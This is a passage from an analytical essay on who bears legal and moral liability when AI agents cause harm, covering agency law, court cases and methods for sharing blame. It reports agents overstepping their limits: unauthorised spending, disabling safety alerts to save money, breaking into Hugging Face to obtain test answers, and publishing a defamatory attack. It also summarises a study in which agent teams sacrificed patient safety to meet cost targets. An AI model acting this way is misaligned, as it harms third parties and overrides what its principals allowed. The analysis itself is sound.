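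The word "agent" can be confusing here, because in the law of agency it means a human being or a company, such as an estate agent or a sales representative. This law determines when a representative's promise commits the principal to a deal, and when the principal must pay for a wrong that the representative committed. The tests differ, so a principal may have to pay for the wrong even when not bound by the deal.

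### Deals made in someone else's name

A representative with authority can commit the principal to a deal. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), actual authority covers whatever the representative reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. It also covers steps the job obviously requires, so someone told to ship a crate to Rotterdam may pay the freight.

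The natural way to apply this to the Davos case is to imagine a sensible human assistant given the same request. The assistant would have written to the organisers and perhaps accepted a small registration fee, but would surely have woken Heyneman before promising 24,000 francs. The answer would change if Heyneman had told the agent to spend whatever it took. A court can reason this way without deciding whether software has beliefs, although the Restatement's wording assumes a representative who has them.

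Apparent authority protects the other party to a deal by binding a principal who never agreed to it, provided that the other party reasonably believed the representative had authority and that the belief came from something the principal said or did. The representative's own assurances don't count, because otherwise anyone could gain authority by claiming to have it. The Swiss businessman would therefore have to rely on something from Heyneman rather than the agent's word, most likely the account that sent the messages. If they came from Heyneman's own address with no sign that software had written them, the businessman would have thought he was dealing with Heyneman in person, and a court might well hold Heyneman to the promise. If the messages disclosed that an AI agent was writing, the businessman had good reason to ask a human to confirm so large a promise before accepting it.

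Apparent authority can also arise when a company puts a chatbot on its website to talk to customers. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a British case known from a social media post. A customer reportedly spent an hour getting a small firm's chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the firm cancelled. But a customer who spent an hour pushing for a bigger discount can hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the firm wanted to sell at that price.

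A principal can also adopt an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The principal can do this by words or by conduct, such as taking the benefit of the deal, but must know the important facts and cannot accept only part of the deal. Heyneman told the organisers that he could not pay, which suggests he did not ratify the sponsorship. He later paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend, but that looks more like a new deal than acceptance of the sponsorship. His position would have been weaker if he had let the organisers print his company's name on a banner before complaining.

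Ratification may matter more for AI agents than for human representatives, because operators often learn of a step after it has happened. It also applies to wrongs, and some American courts treat an employer's decision to keep a misbehaving employee as evidence of it. MJ Rathbun's operator rebuked the agent after the attack on Shambaugh but left it running. A lawyer for Shambaugh could argue that leaving it running is similar evidence of ratification, though the operator would point to the rebuke.

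If there was neither authority nor ratification, the businessman has no contract with Heyneman. Swiss law, which may well govern the deal, has broadly similar rules. If a human representative had made the deal, the businessman could sue the representative, because English and American law treat a person who claims authority as guaranteeing that they have it. An AI agent has no money to honour a guarantee. The businessman therefore bears any loss unless he can show that Heyneman or the agent's maker was careless, and courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss.

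### Wrongs committed on someone else's business

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for the wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and trained them. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, has some control over it and can insure against accidents.

An employer is not liable for everything an employee does. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a pedestrian in the City of London, and the cart's owner claimed that his men's work did not take them there. Baron Parke told the jury that the owner was liable if the men had made a detour while doing his work, but not if the driver was "going on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian.

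An employer can be liable for something an employee does against orders, because disobedience alone does not make an act a "frolic" outside the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across a rival's bus to keep it from picking up passengers, despite a written order not to obstruct other buses. The company could still be liable, because he was trying to win customers for it. By contrast, in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), a supermarket chain's employee published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the chain was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta against it rather than trying to further its business.

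Under these cases, an agent that turns off temperature alerts to save money seems comparable to the bus driver. It is doing its assigned job badly, and that would be true even if its instructions forbade it to touch safety equipment.

A client is much less likely to be liable for an independent contractor's wrongs than an employer is for an employee's. A householder, for example, does not normally pay if their plumber carelessly floods the flat below. The main difference is that an employer has the right to direct how the work is done, whereas a client specifies a result and leaves the method to the contractor. Clients can still be liable for some especially dangerous work and for duties that the law does not let people hand over to others. A client who carelessly chose an incompetent contractor is also liable, but for the client's own carelessness.

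### The missing wrong

Neither set of rules was written for software. A comment to section 1.04 of the 2006 Restatement states that a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". It calls programs instrumentalities of the people who use them, and treats an unanticipated malfunction like that of any other tool.

Vicarious liability also requires a wrong, because it makes one person pay for another's. If a van driver has a heart attack that nobody could have predicted and hits a cyclist, the driver was not negligent, and the employer has nothing to be vicariously liable for. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so in law it cannot be negligent. Read strictly, the rules would let a distributor replace a hundred careless clerks with equally careless agents and shed all its vicarious liability. The customer in the medicine case could still sue on the storage contract,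 because the distributor cannot escape its own promise by giving the work to a machine. But Hugging Face and Shambaugh had no contract with anyone who ran the agents that harmed them.

The Restatement treats the agent as a mere instrument, which works fairly well for deals. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing. But if every output of a program counts as its user's act, Heyneman loses the protection that limits on authority would give him. For wrongs, by contrast, treating the agent as an instrument makes the user liable for too little, because users are normally liable only for using a tool carelessly.

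Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argue that a program could be a legal agent without being a legal person. Enslaved people in ancient Rome, whom the law treated as property, made contracts that bound their owners. Under this approach, Heyneman would not be bound by a promise outside his agent's authority unless the businessman had reasonably relied on something Heyneman did. This fits deals better than the instrument view does, but it does not by itself establish the missing wrong.

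In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI propose a more direct remedy, which is to give AI agents legal duties but no rights. An agent with a duty to take reasonable care could breach it by turning off the alerts, and the distributor could then be vicariously liable. The proposal avoids the question of legal personhood, but someone would have to decide what reasonable care means for a system with such uneven abilities. Courts would probably also want a legislature to create the duties first.

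One can reach much the same result by treating the agent's work, for liability only, as if a human had done it. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by an expert group advising the European Commission, recommends this. If a machine did a job that an employee or other helper might have done, its operator would be as liable for the machine as for the human. The group added that once machines outperform people at a task, the comparison should be with other available machines. Section 7.04 of the 2006 Restatement is a small precedent in American law. Under it, a principal can be liable for conduct within a representative's actual authority if the same conduct by the principal would have been a wrong, even if the representative committed none. Treating the agent's work as a human's seems the most practical of the answers, because courts already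 know how to judge whether a clerk was careless. However, it doesn't help with tasks that no clerk could have attempted, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Yao's scheme

Yao uses agency doctrines only as analogies, which avoids the dispute over whether a program can legally be an agent. He borrows them because courts have long used them to decide who controlled a joint undertaking and when somebody departed from it. He matches each type of interaction in his scheme to its own doctrine, and he divides joint planning in two, depending on whether the AI carries out a human's goal or a human acts on the AI's advice.

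| Type of interaction | Borrowed doctrine | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | Ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings | The maker, if the tool or its warnings were defective |
| Joint planning: the agent chooses how to reach a human's goal | The control test for independent contractors | Whoever gave the agent dangerous powers without limits; also the user, if the user controlled or knowingly approved the step |
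| Joint planning: a human acts on the AI's recommendation | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer if the interface hid how uncertain the advice was; the human if it was clear and the human failed to check |
| Autonomous drift | Frolic, followed by strict product liability | The developer |

A court would classify a harmful step by checking the interaction log for a chain of declared subgoals and tool calls that connects the step to a goal a human set. A step with such a chain counts as joint planning, even if nobody authorised it. The step counts as drift if the chain is missing or leads to a new final aim that nobody put to the user. The court would also check whether the agent had permission for the step, and whether it did something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders without asking for confirmation. A missing confirmation does not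 change the category, but it is evidence that the developer or integrator built the agent badly.

Under this test, the Davos sponsorship was joint planning, because a sponsorship is a way of getting into the event. Yao would not make Heyneman liable merely for his general request, and would look instead at whoever let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Turning off the alerts was also joint planning, since it saved money. The break-in at Hugging Face, the most alarming conduct in the four cases, was probably joint planning rather than drift, because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them, and each step plausibly led towards that.

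MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh is harder to classify. Yao thinks it moved towards drift when the agent turned criticism of its code into a personal attack. But the operator had asked for blog posts about the work, and the agent's personality file included an instruction not to stand down. A lawyer could fairly easily argue that the post followed from those instructions.

The scheme relies heavily on the log, which the developer or operator usually controls. Yao sensibly suggests that when a log is missing or suspiciously thin, a court could assume the worst about what it would have contained, or make the party that kept it prove its case. But a full and fluent log can also mislead, because the agent writes its own subgoals and a language model can supply a plausible reason for almost any step. If a written reason moves a case from one category to another, companies will have an incentive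 to build agents that write reasons that favor the company.

### Would drift free the operator when the agent is most dangerous?

Under Yao's approach, a user is not vicariously liable when an agent drifts from the plan, just as an employer is not liable when an employee is on a frolic. This is hard to accept when an operator has let an agent run for days without checking it. The longer an agent runs unsupervised, the more chances it has to drift, so the operator who checked least would have the strongest argument that the agent had abandoned the plan.

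Joint planning doesn't restore the operator's liability, because clients aren't usually liable for their contractors' wrongs. The scheme leaves almost no vicarious liability once a person sets a goal and lets the agent choose the method, whether or not the agent drifts. This is hard to square with the control test the scheme borrows. American courts generally ask whether the principal had the *right* to control how the work was done, even if the principal never used it. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions halfway through a task, take away its tools or stop it altogether, which is more power than a client has over a plumber. On the ordinary test, then, an AI agent resembles an employee more than a contractor.

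The frolic comparison has a similar weakness. An employee on a frolic is pursuing some purpose of their own, such as seeing a friend or hurting the employer. An agent that replaces its subgoals has no private purposes of this kind. A closer precedent is *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunken sailor returning to a Coast Guard ship in a Brooklyn dry dock turned wheels that let water in, damaging the ship and the dock. Although he was not serving the government in any ordinary sense, the court held it liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship and its crew there. Drift is similarly a characteristic risk of running agents. An agent that an outsider has hijacked through instructions hidden on a web page would be a better candidate for a frolic, because it is working for someone else.

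Yao can answer that the operator escapes only vicarious liability and would still have to pay for their own carelessness. For the attack on Shambaugh, he would ask how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warning signs. Someone who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode may share the fault, but that does not excuse a developer whose agent can publish false accusations without a check. Moving liability to the developer also makes some sense, because the developer can add a confirmation step for every user at once and usually has more money than a hobbyist.

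But that answer works only if the victim can identify the developer and successfully sue it. MJ Rathbun's operator had spread the work across several providers' models. If a court attributed the attack to drift and found no provider's product defective, Shambaugh would get compensation only by proving that the operator was careless. It would be safer to hold both the operator and the developer liable to the victim and let them dispute their shares afterwards.

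### What courts have decided so far

In *Quoine v B2C2*, computer programs made a trade that no human trader would have made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2 traded on it with a program that its author had set to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each when the list of orders became empty or unusually thin. In April 2017, Quoine's systems failed and placed buy orders for some customers at around that price, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Four judges upheld a decision against Quoine, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

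Quoine argued that the contracts could be undone because the buyers were mistaken and B2C2 must have known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that programs can form a contract without either side knowing its terms, and that the court should look at what the programmer knew between writing the program and the making of the contract. A contract can be undone if the programmer wrote the program knowing that only a mistaken party would ever accept its offer, and meaning to profit from that, even without foreseeing the exact mistake. It can also be undone if someone learns of a mistake later and leaves the program running to exploit it. Boonen, B2C2's programmer, had no such knowledge, so Quoine's argument failed. Lord Mance dissented. He would have allowed the trades to be undone because any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances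 would have recognised a fundamental error.

The majority's reasoning depends on the programs being deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. A court can then work back from a trade to what the programmer intended. Nobody at any company wrote the offer to pay 24,000 francs for a Davos sponsorship, and a court working back from it would find only a model, some tools and one sentence from Heyneman. *Quoine* therefore leaves open how courts should treat mistakes in deals made by less predictable systems, which is the subject of *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*.

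Applying *Quoine* unchanged could produce odd results. Suppose an AI purchasing agent records in its notes that a supplier has left a zero off a price, then buys the goods at once. If a human buyer had done the same, the law would normally treat the buyer's knowledge as the employer's, and the supplier could probably get out of the sale. Under *Quoine*, a court would look for a human who knew about the mistake, find nobody, and let the company keep the goods. It would be fairer to attribute the agent's recorded observation to the company, and the notes make that observation unusually easy to prove.

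The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested applying for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's staff later said the airline did not allow this. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

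Air Canada may never have argued that its chatbot was responsible for itself, although people often cite the case for that defence. A message to a legal mailing list (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) quotes the passage in which the tribunal complained that the airline had not explained why it should escape liability. The tribunal wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this a remarkable submission and held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

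This is the instrument view again. The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, so it did not need vicarious liability. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a system that only answered questions about its owner's policy. It would help someone misled by a company's agent, but it offers little guidance on an agent that acts against strangers.

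In May 2026, a regional court in Munich was stricter with Google. Searches for a publisher had produced AI summaries, which Google calls AI Overviews, describing the publisher as known for dubious practices such as subscription traps. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the publisher's name. The AI had apparently confused the publisher with other businesses, though none of the linked pages connected it to them.

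The court, LG München I (2026), held that the AI summaries were Google's own statements because they drew new conclusions in new words. It held Google responsible for them because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence the algorithms. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that sensible users would check the links, but the court found that a reader's ability to check a statement elsewhere did not excuse whoever made it. Under the German rule the court applied, the publisher did not have to prove fault, but the remedy was an order to stop making the claims, with fines for disobedience, rather than compensation.

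*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a pattern of courts accepting similar liability under different statutes, in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the search company's own commercial communication, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other websites. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) prefers the Berlin view and warns that Munich's could make companies remove too much. The two decisions conflict less than this suggests, because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, while the Munich case concerned false accusations. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Security Management, and the losing side in Hamm has permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

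The Munich court's reasoning fits common sense, and it would suit OpenAI's test, where the same company trained the model and ran the agents. It is harder to apply when different parties do these things. Google was developer, integrator and operator, so the court could say that only Google had influence over the AI. Anthropic or OpenAI controls how a model behaves in general, while a hobbyist running an agent decides whether to tell it not to stand down. A rule based on control could attribute the attack on Shambaugh to either of them, or both.

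### Senator Warner's bill

American lawmakers have begun proposing legal duties for agents. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill is mainly about competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let people use agents of their choice to shop, post and manage accounts. In return, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act* summary, agents would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee or lawyer must towards a client.

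The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) spells out what this loyalty involves. An agent may not manage a user's affairs to benefit itself at the user's expense, in a way that causes the user foreseeable harm, or against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records that the user can see, and get specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. Users cannot waive these duties. The draft is relevant to the missing-wrong objection because it places the duties on the software itself. The company offering the agent must take reasonable measures to make it comply, and a pattern of violations counts as the company's own for enforcement and for removal from a federal register.

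The draft also requires a way to verify that a user has authorised an agent. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, would make rules so that platforms could check an agent's requests and users could easily withdraw permission. A federal standards body would identify or develop credentials that limit what an agent may do. Such credentials would make apparent authority much easier to judge. If the Swiss businessman had been able to see that Heyneman's agent could spend nothing without approval, he could not reasonably have believed he had a sponsor. But the bill covers dealings with large platforms, not emails to a businessman. Its duty of loyalty is also owed to the user, so an agent could defame a stranger without breaching it.

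Even when an agent has a valid credential on a covered platform, the bill does not settle who pays if the agent misreads its instructions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not address whether the user must pay for the room, or how the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider should share the loss. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

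## How is responsibility divided when many people each contributed a little?

If an agent books a hotel room that costs too much, at least four parties may have to share the bill, but the medicine case involves far more people. Hundreds of engineers worked on the developer's model, a team at the integrator chose the agent's permissions, a manager at the distributor set the goal, and a reviewer skimmed the summaries. Many of them did something that was necessary for the medicines to get warm and spoil, but no one's actions look, on their own, like destroying $1 million of stock.

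Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, a name from Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The paper is about governments, where so many officials shape a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions. Blaming whoever was formally in charge can mean punishing a minister for something the minister could not have prevented. Blaming the whole department treats the official who objected the same as the official who caused the trouble.

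Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing some of them. The programmers had made errors, the manufacturer had replaced the physical safety locks of earlier models with software, and hospital staff had got used to obscure error messages that usually meant nothing. Nissenbaum warned that people can still be responsible for a harm even when it is hard to tell who they are.

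Nissenbaum and her colleagues returned to the problem of many hands in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). By then companies were building products on general models that other companies had trained, so many people could have contributed to a single component before anyone used it. If a model was used where it shouldn't have been, its maker could blame the buyer for using it there, and the buyer could blame the maker for not saying where it was suitable. An agent's developer and integrator can blame each other in much the same way.

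### What each person knew and could have done

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) judges people one at a time. On this view, someone is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their act or failure to act helped cause it, and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. This is ordinary morality, and Thompson's contribution is mostly to show that the excuses people make inside organisations are weaker than they seem.

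Thompson rejects the familiar excuse that somebody else would have done the same. OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised on 27 June that the test run need not stop, could perhaps have said that any colleague would have given that advice. Thompson argues that if this excuses one person, it excuses each colleague in turn, leaving nobody responsible.

Ignorance is a better excuse, but only if it was neither deliberate nor careless. MJ Rathbun's operator switched models so that each provider would know only part of what the agent was doing, which partly excuses the providers. It doesn't excuse the operator, who arranged the providers' ignorance and then told the agent not to ask questions. Thompson thinks an executive can be responsible without foreseeing the exact mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when a drilling crew is under pressure to finish quickly. An agent told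 only to cut costs is under similar pressure.

Officials also say that they had no choice. They usually mean that they disliked all their options, which narrows what we can blame them for but does not remove the blame. A version of this argument has appeared in American medicine. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' group, adopted the position that a hospital, insurer or technology vendor should be responsible when the *required* use of a particular AI product leads to harmful errors. The association wants to protect its members, but a doctor who was ordered to use a product did have less choice than the hospital that gave the order.

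More generally, the association holds that accountability should fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. This is hard to apply because an AI company understands its model better and a hospital understands its patients better, so each can sincerely believe the other is best placed to prevent harm. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, who described "a standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will control agents and answer for them. Anderson said that in most states the healthcare provider is still the liable party.

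Thompson accepts that judging individuals has a limit. After a large oil spill, the mistakes of everyone at fault can still seem small beside the damage. For these cases he adds responsibility for design, in which an organisation names people in advance to watch for faults in how it works and get them fixed, so that we know whom to blame if the faults persist. These overseers need both independence and the inside knowledge that people mostly get by being close to their colleagues, and Thompson admits that these requirements conflict.

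Thompson also criticizes inquiries that refuse to name anyone. The 9/11 Commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and he argues that this made its report a poorer guide for later officials. The same objection applies to the blameless post-mortems that AI companies borrow from engineering, although engineers would answer that people tell the truth more readily when they won't be punished for it.

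A lawsuit against a company can leave the same question open. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other alleged cyberattacks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A judgment against OpenAI might compensate people and change the company's behaviour, but it might not establish who should have kept the tests from restarting on 7 July.

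### Matthias's responsibility gap

Thompson assumes that somebody knew enough, or should have. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when machines learn, there may be no such person. We blame people only for what they control, and controlling a machine requires being able to predict roughly what it will do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules. Its maker and operator can no longer predict what it will do, so blaming either would be unjust. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

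Most of today's agents do not fit his description exactly, because the underlying model usually stays fixed while the agent works. They are unpredictable mainly because their goals are open-ended and they write their own notes, and occasionally their own instructions. This difference matters little to the argument, which depends on nobody being able to predict the harm.

A responsibility gap looks like a problem of many hands from outside, because in both cases nobody accepts responsibility. But in a problem of many hands, people do share the blame, however widely it is spread. One reply to Matthias is therefore that his gap is only a problem of many hands that nobody has finished investigating. On this view, people look for one person who controlled the machine, fail to find one, and conclude too quickly that nobody had any control over it.

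*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) defends a careful version of this reply. Porter points out that we do not need to measure everyone's causal contribution before blaming anyone, because blame is not proportional to the size of the contribution. Someone who contributed a little but knew the danger can deserve more blame than someone who contributed a lot without knowing it. Porter also accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when the harm occurs, and in those cases bases responsibility on the earlier decision to hand the task to a machine. Those who designed and approved the system share responsibility for what follows with those who put it to use. They deserve blame if they were careless or if the purpose was not important enough to justify the risk they imposed on others.

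The medicine case is a fair test of both views. Suppose that the customer's investigators establish these facts:

| Party | What it knew or should have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its models sometimes drop safeguards to meet a target | Trained them not to, or warned integrators clearly |
| Integrator | The agent could change safety settings without asking | Required a person to approve such changes |
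| Distributor | The alerts protected customers' medicines | Kept the alerts out of the agent's reach |
| Reviewer | That day's summary said the alerts were off | Read it and turned them back on |

Each party knew something that called for a precaution and did not take it, so there is no gap in responsibility here, even though nobody foresaw the events of day 61 in detail.

In a harder case, only the developer might know about the dropped safeguards and only the distributor might know what the alerts were for, so nobody could have connected the two. Porter discusses a related worry, raised by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, that a group may know things which none of its members knows. But we can still ask why the developer did not pass on its test results, and why the distributor did not ask for them before deploying the agent in a cold store. The answer to one of these questions will usually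 identify somebody who should have acted differently.

The example would contain a real gap only if everyone had been much more careful. Suppose no model had ever dropped a safeguard in testing, the integrator and the distributor had jointly listed the forbidden settings, and the reviewer had read every summary. Suppose the alerts still turned off because the agent changed an energy-saving mode that nobody knew was connected to them. Thompson would then have nobody to blame. Porter could still ask whether cheaper storage was worth any risk to medicines, but after so many precautions the answer might well be yes. Such cases can therefore exist, as Matthias argued, though his critics are right that they are rarer than people suppose. Someone may still have to pay when nobody is to blame, as the distributor would here under its storage contract with the customer.

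### Chains of sub-agents

An agent that delegates to other agents seems to add many more contributors. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot sets up several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user asked only for something lawful and did not know about the copying, the developer can argue that it sells a general tool with many legitimate uses, and nobody can sue the bots. Mukherjee and Chang call the result an "accountability chasm".

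That description slightly overstates the problem. If one company's agent creates fifty sub-agents, the number of people and companies involved stays the same. The chain mainly loses information, because each handover restates the task and may leave out a limit, and each sub-agent sees only its own part. The number of responsible parties does grow when the sub-agents belong to different companies, and each company has its own secrets, records and lawyers.

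For these longer chains, *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a rule that puts responsibility on whoever accepts each output. The model's provider is responsible for answering a prompt, and the integrator for acting on the answer, because neither is obliged to do so. The user has the final responsibility for using the chain at all. This rule would give every company a reason to check what it receives. But it passes responsibility towards the people who know least, and people use long-horizon agents precisely so that they do not have to check each output. Burgess allows that negligence earlier in the chain could change how responsibility is divided, and in practice that exception might decide most cases.

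Agents can also behave differently in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had five of Anthropic's Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

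The teams sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the two Opus models closest to it in ability, and 5 or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume from testing one agent that a team will behave the same way, or from testing a team on one job that the result will hold for another.

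Across the five models, a single agent caught about 24 points more sepsis cases than a team. The researchers trace much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for bystanders each leaving it to somebody else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. Controlling for testing, noticing and attempted repairs reduced the gap to about 4 points, so these factors account for 84% of it. The link was weaker in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models tested, also labelled the behaviour in the transcripts, so the exact percentage may be less reliable.

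Here the agents did harm by keeping to their instructions, because each stayed within its own piece of the program. People usually worry about agents exceeding their instructions. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Even telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap in the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety document for all the agents. Thompson recommends something very similar for human organisations.

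None of this makes the agents answerable in the way people are. Someone at the integrator or the operator decides how to arrange a team of agents, and ignorance is a weaker excuse for that person now than it was before November 2026.

### Calculating shares

Four parties can be responsible for the same outcome to different degrees. *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, proposes a way to measure those degrees. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that party's act alone to decide whether the outcome happened. If the party's act was not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

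For example, if a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

In the case in the table above, any one of the four safeguards would have saved the medicines if it had worked, so each party was decisive and scores 1. The scores would be different if two parties had separately disabled the alerts and either act alone would have been enough. Each of those two would score 1/2, because one act would have to be undone before the other became decisive.

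The scores do not have to add up to 1. In the four-safeguard case they add up to 4. This makes sense as a measure of responsibility, because each of the four could have prevented the whole loss, but it does not help to divide the cost of that loss.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, can also divide a loss among the parties at fault. To calculate each party's share, we list every order in which the faults could have happened. In each order, we charge the whole loss to the party whose fault completes it, and then we average each party's charges over all the orders. If four parties each commit one fault and the loss needs all four, the last fault always completes it. Each party comes last in six of the 24 possible orders, so each party's share is a quarter of the loss.

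The two methods also differ when the parties' positions are unequal. Suppose the medicines spoiled because the store overheated and the integrator had let the agent turn off the alerts. Suppose also that a maintenance firm and a warehouse worker each made a mistake that would have overheated the store on its own.

| What the loss required | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| All four parties' faults | 1 each | 1/4 each |
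| Either of two parties' faults | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| The integrator's fault, and at least one of two others | Integrator 1, the others 1/2 each | Integrator 2/3, the others 1/6 each |

Neither calculation measures how badly people behaved. An integrator that ignored a dozen complaints gets the same score as a reviewer who skimmed one summary. Chockler and Halpern partly address this with a separate measure, blame, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Likewise, a reviewer who thought there was a 1% chance that skipping a summary would be decisive would have a blame of 1/100. A court would want to use the chance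 that a *reasonable* reviewer would have estimated, because relying on the reviewer's own estimate would reward people for not thinking about risk.

Another weakness of Shapley shares is that they depend on who counts as a party. The integrator could have been two companies, one that set the permissions and one that designed the summaries. If the loss would not have happened without a mistake by each, there would be five parties with 1/5 each, and the two companies would together owe 2/5 instead of 1/4 for the same conduct. A firm can also shrink everyone else's share by naming a reviewer who then fails.

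### When one party cannot pay

Courts hear the evidence and choose percentages that seem fair, rather than using either formula. They consider how much each party was at fault and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. This involves a good deal of guesswork, but it lets a jury treat ignoring a dozen complaints as worse than skimming one summary.

Say that a court divides the $1 million loss as 30% to the developer, 20% to the integrator, 45% to the distributor as operator, and 5% to the reviewer. The integrator then turns out to be insolvent. Who bears its $200,000 depends on the rule that the court applies:

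| Party | Share of fault | Pays if each owes only its share | Pays under joint and several liability, with the shortfall spread pro rata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | $300,000 | $375,000 |
| Integrator (insolvent) | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| Distributor | 45% | $450,000 | $562,500 |
| Reviewer | 5% | $50,000 | $62,500 |
| Customer receives | | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

If each party owes only its own share, the customer loses the missing $200,000. Joint and several liability lets the customer collect the whole $1 million from any solvent party, which can then seek contributions from the others. If the court divides the shortfall in proportion to the remaining shares, which add up to 80%, the developer pays 30/80 of the $1 million loss, the distributor 45/80 and the reviewer 5/80. The distributor would probably pay the reviewer's part too, as the reviewer's employer, bringing its total to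 $625,000.

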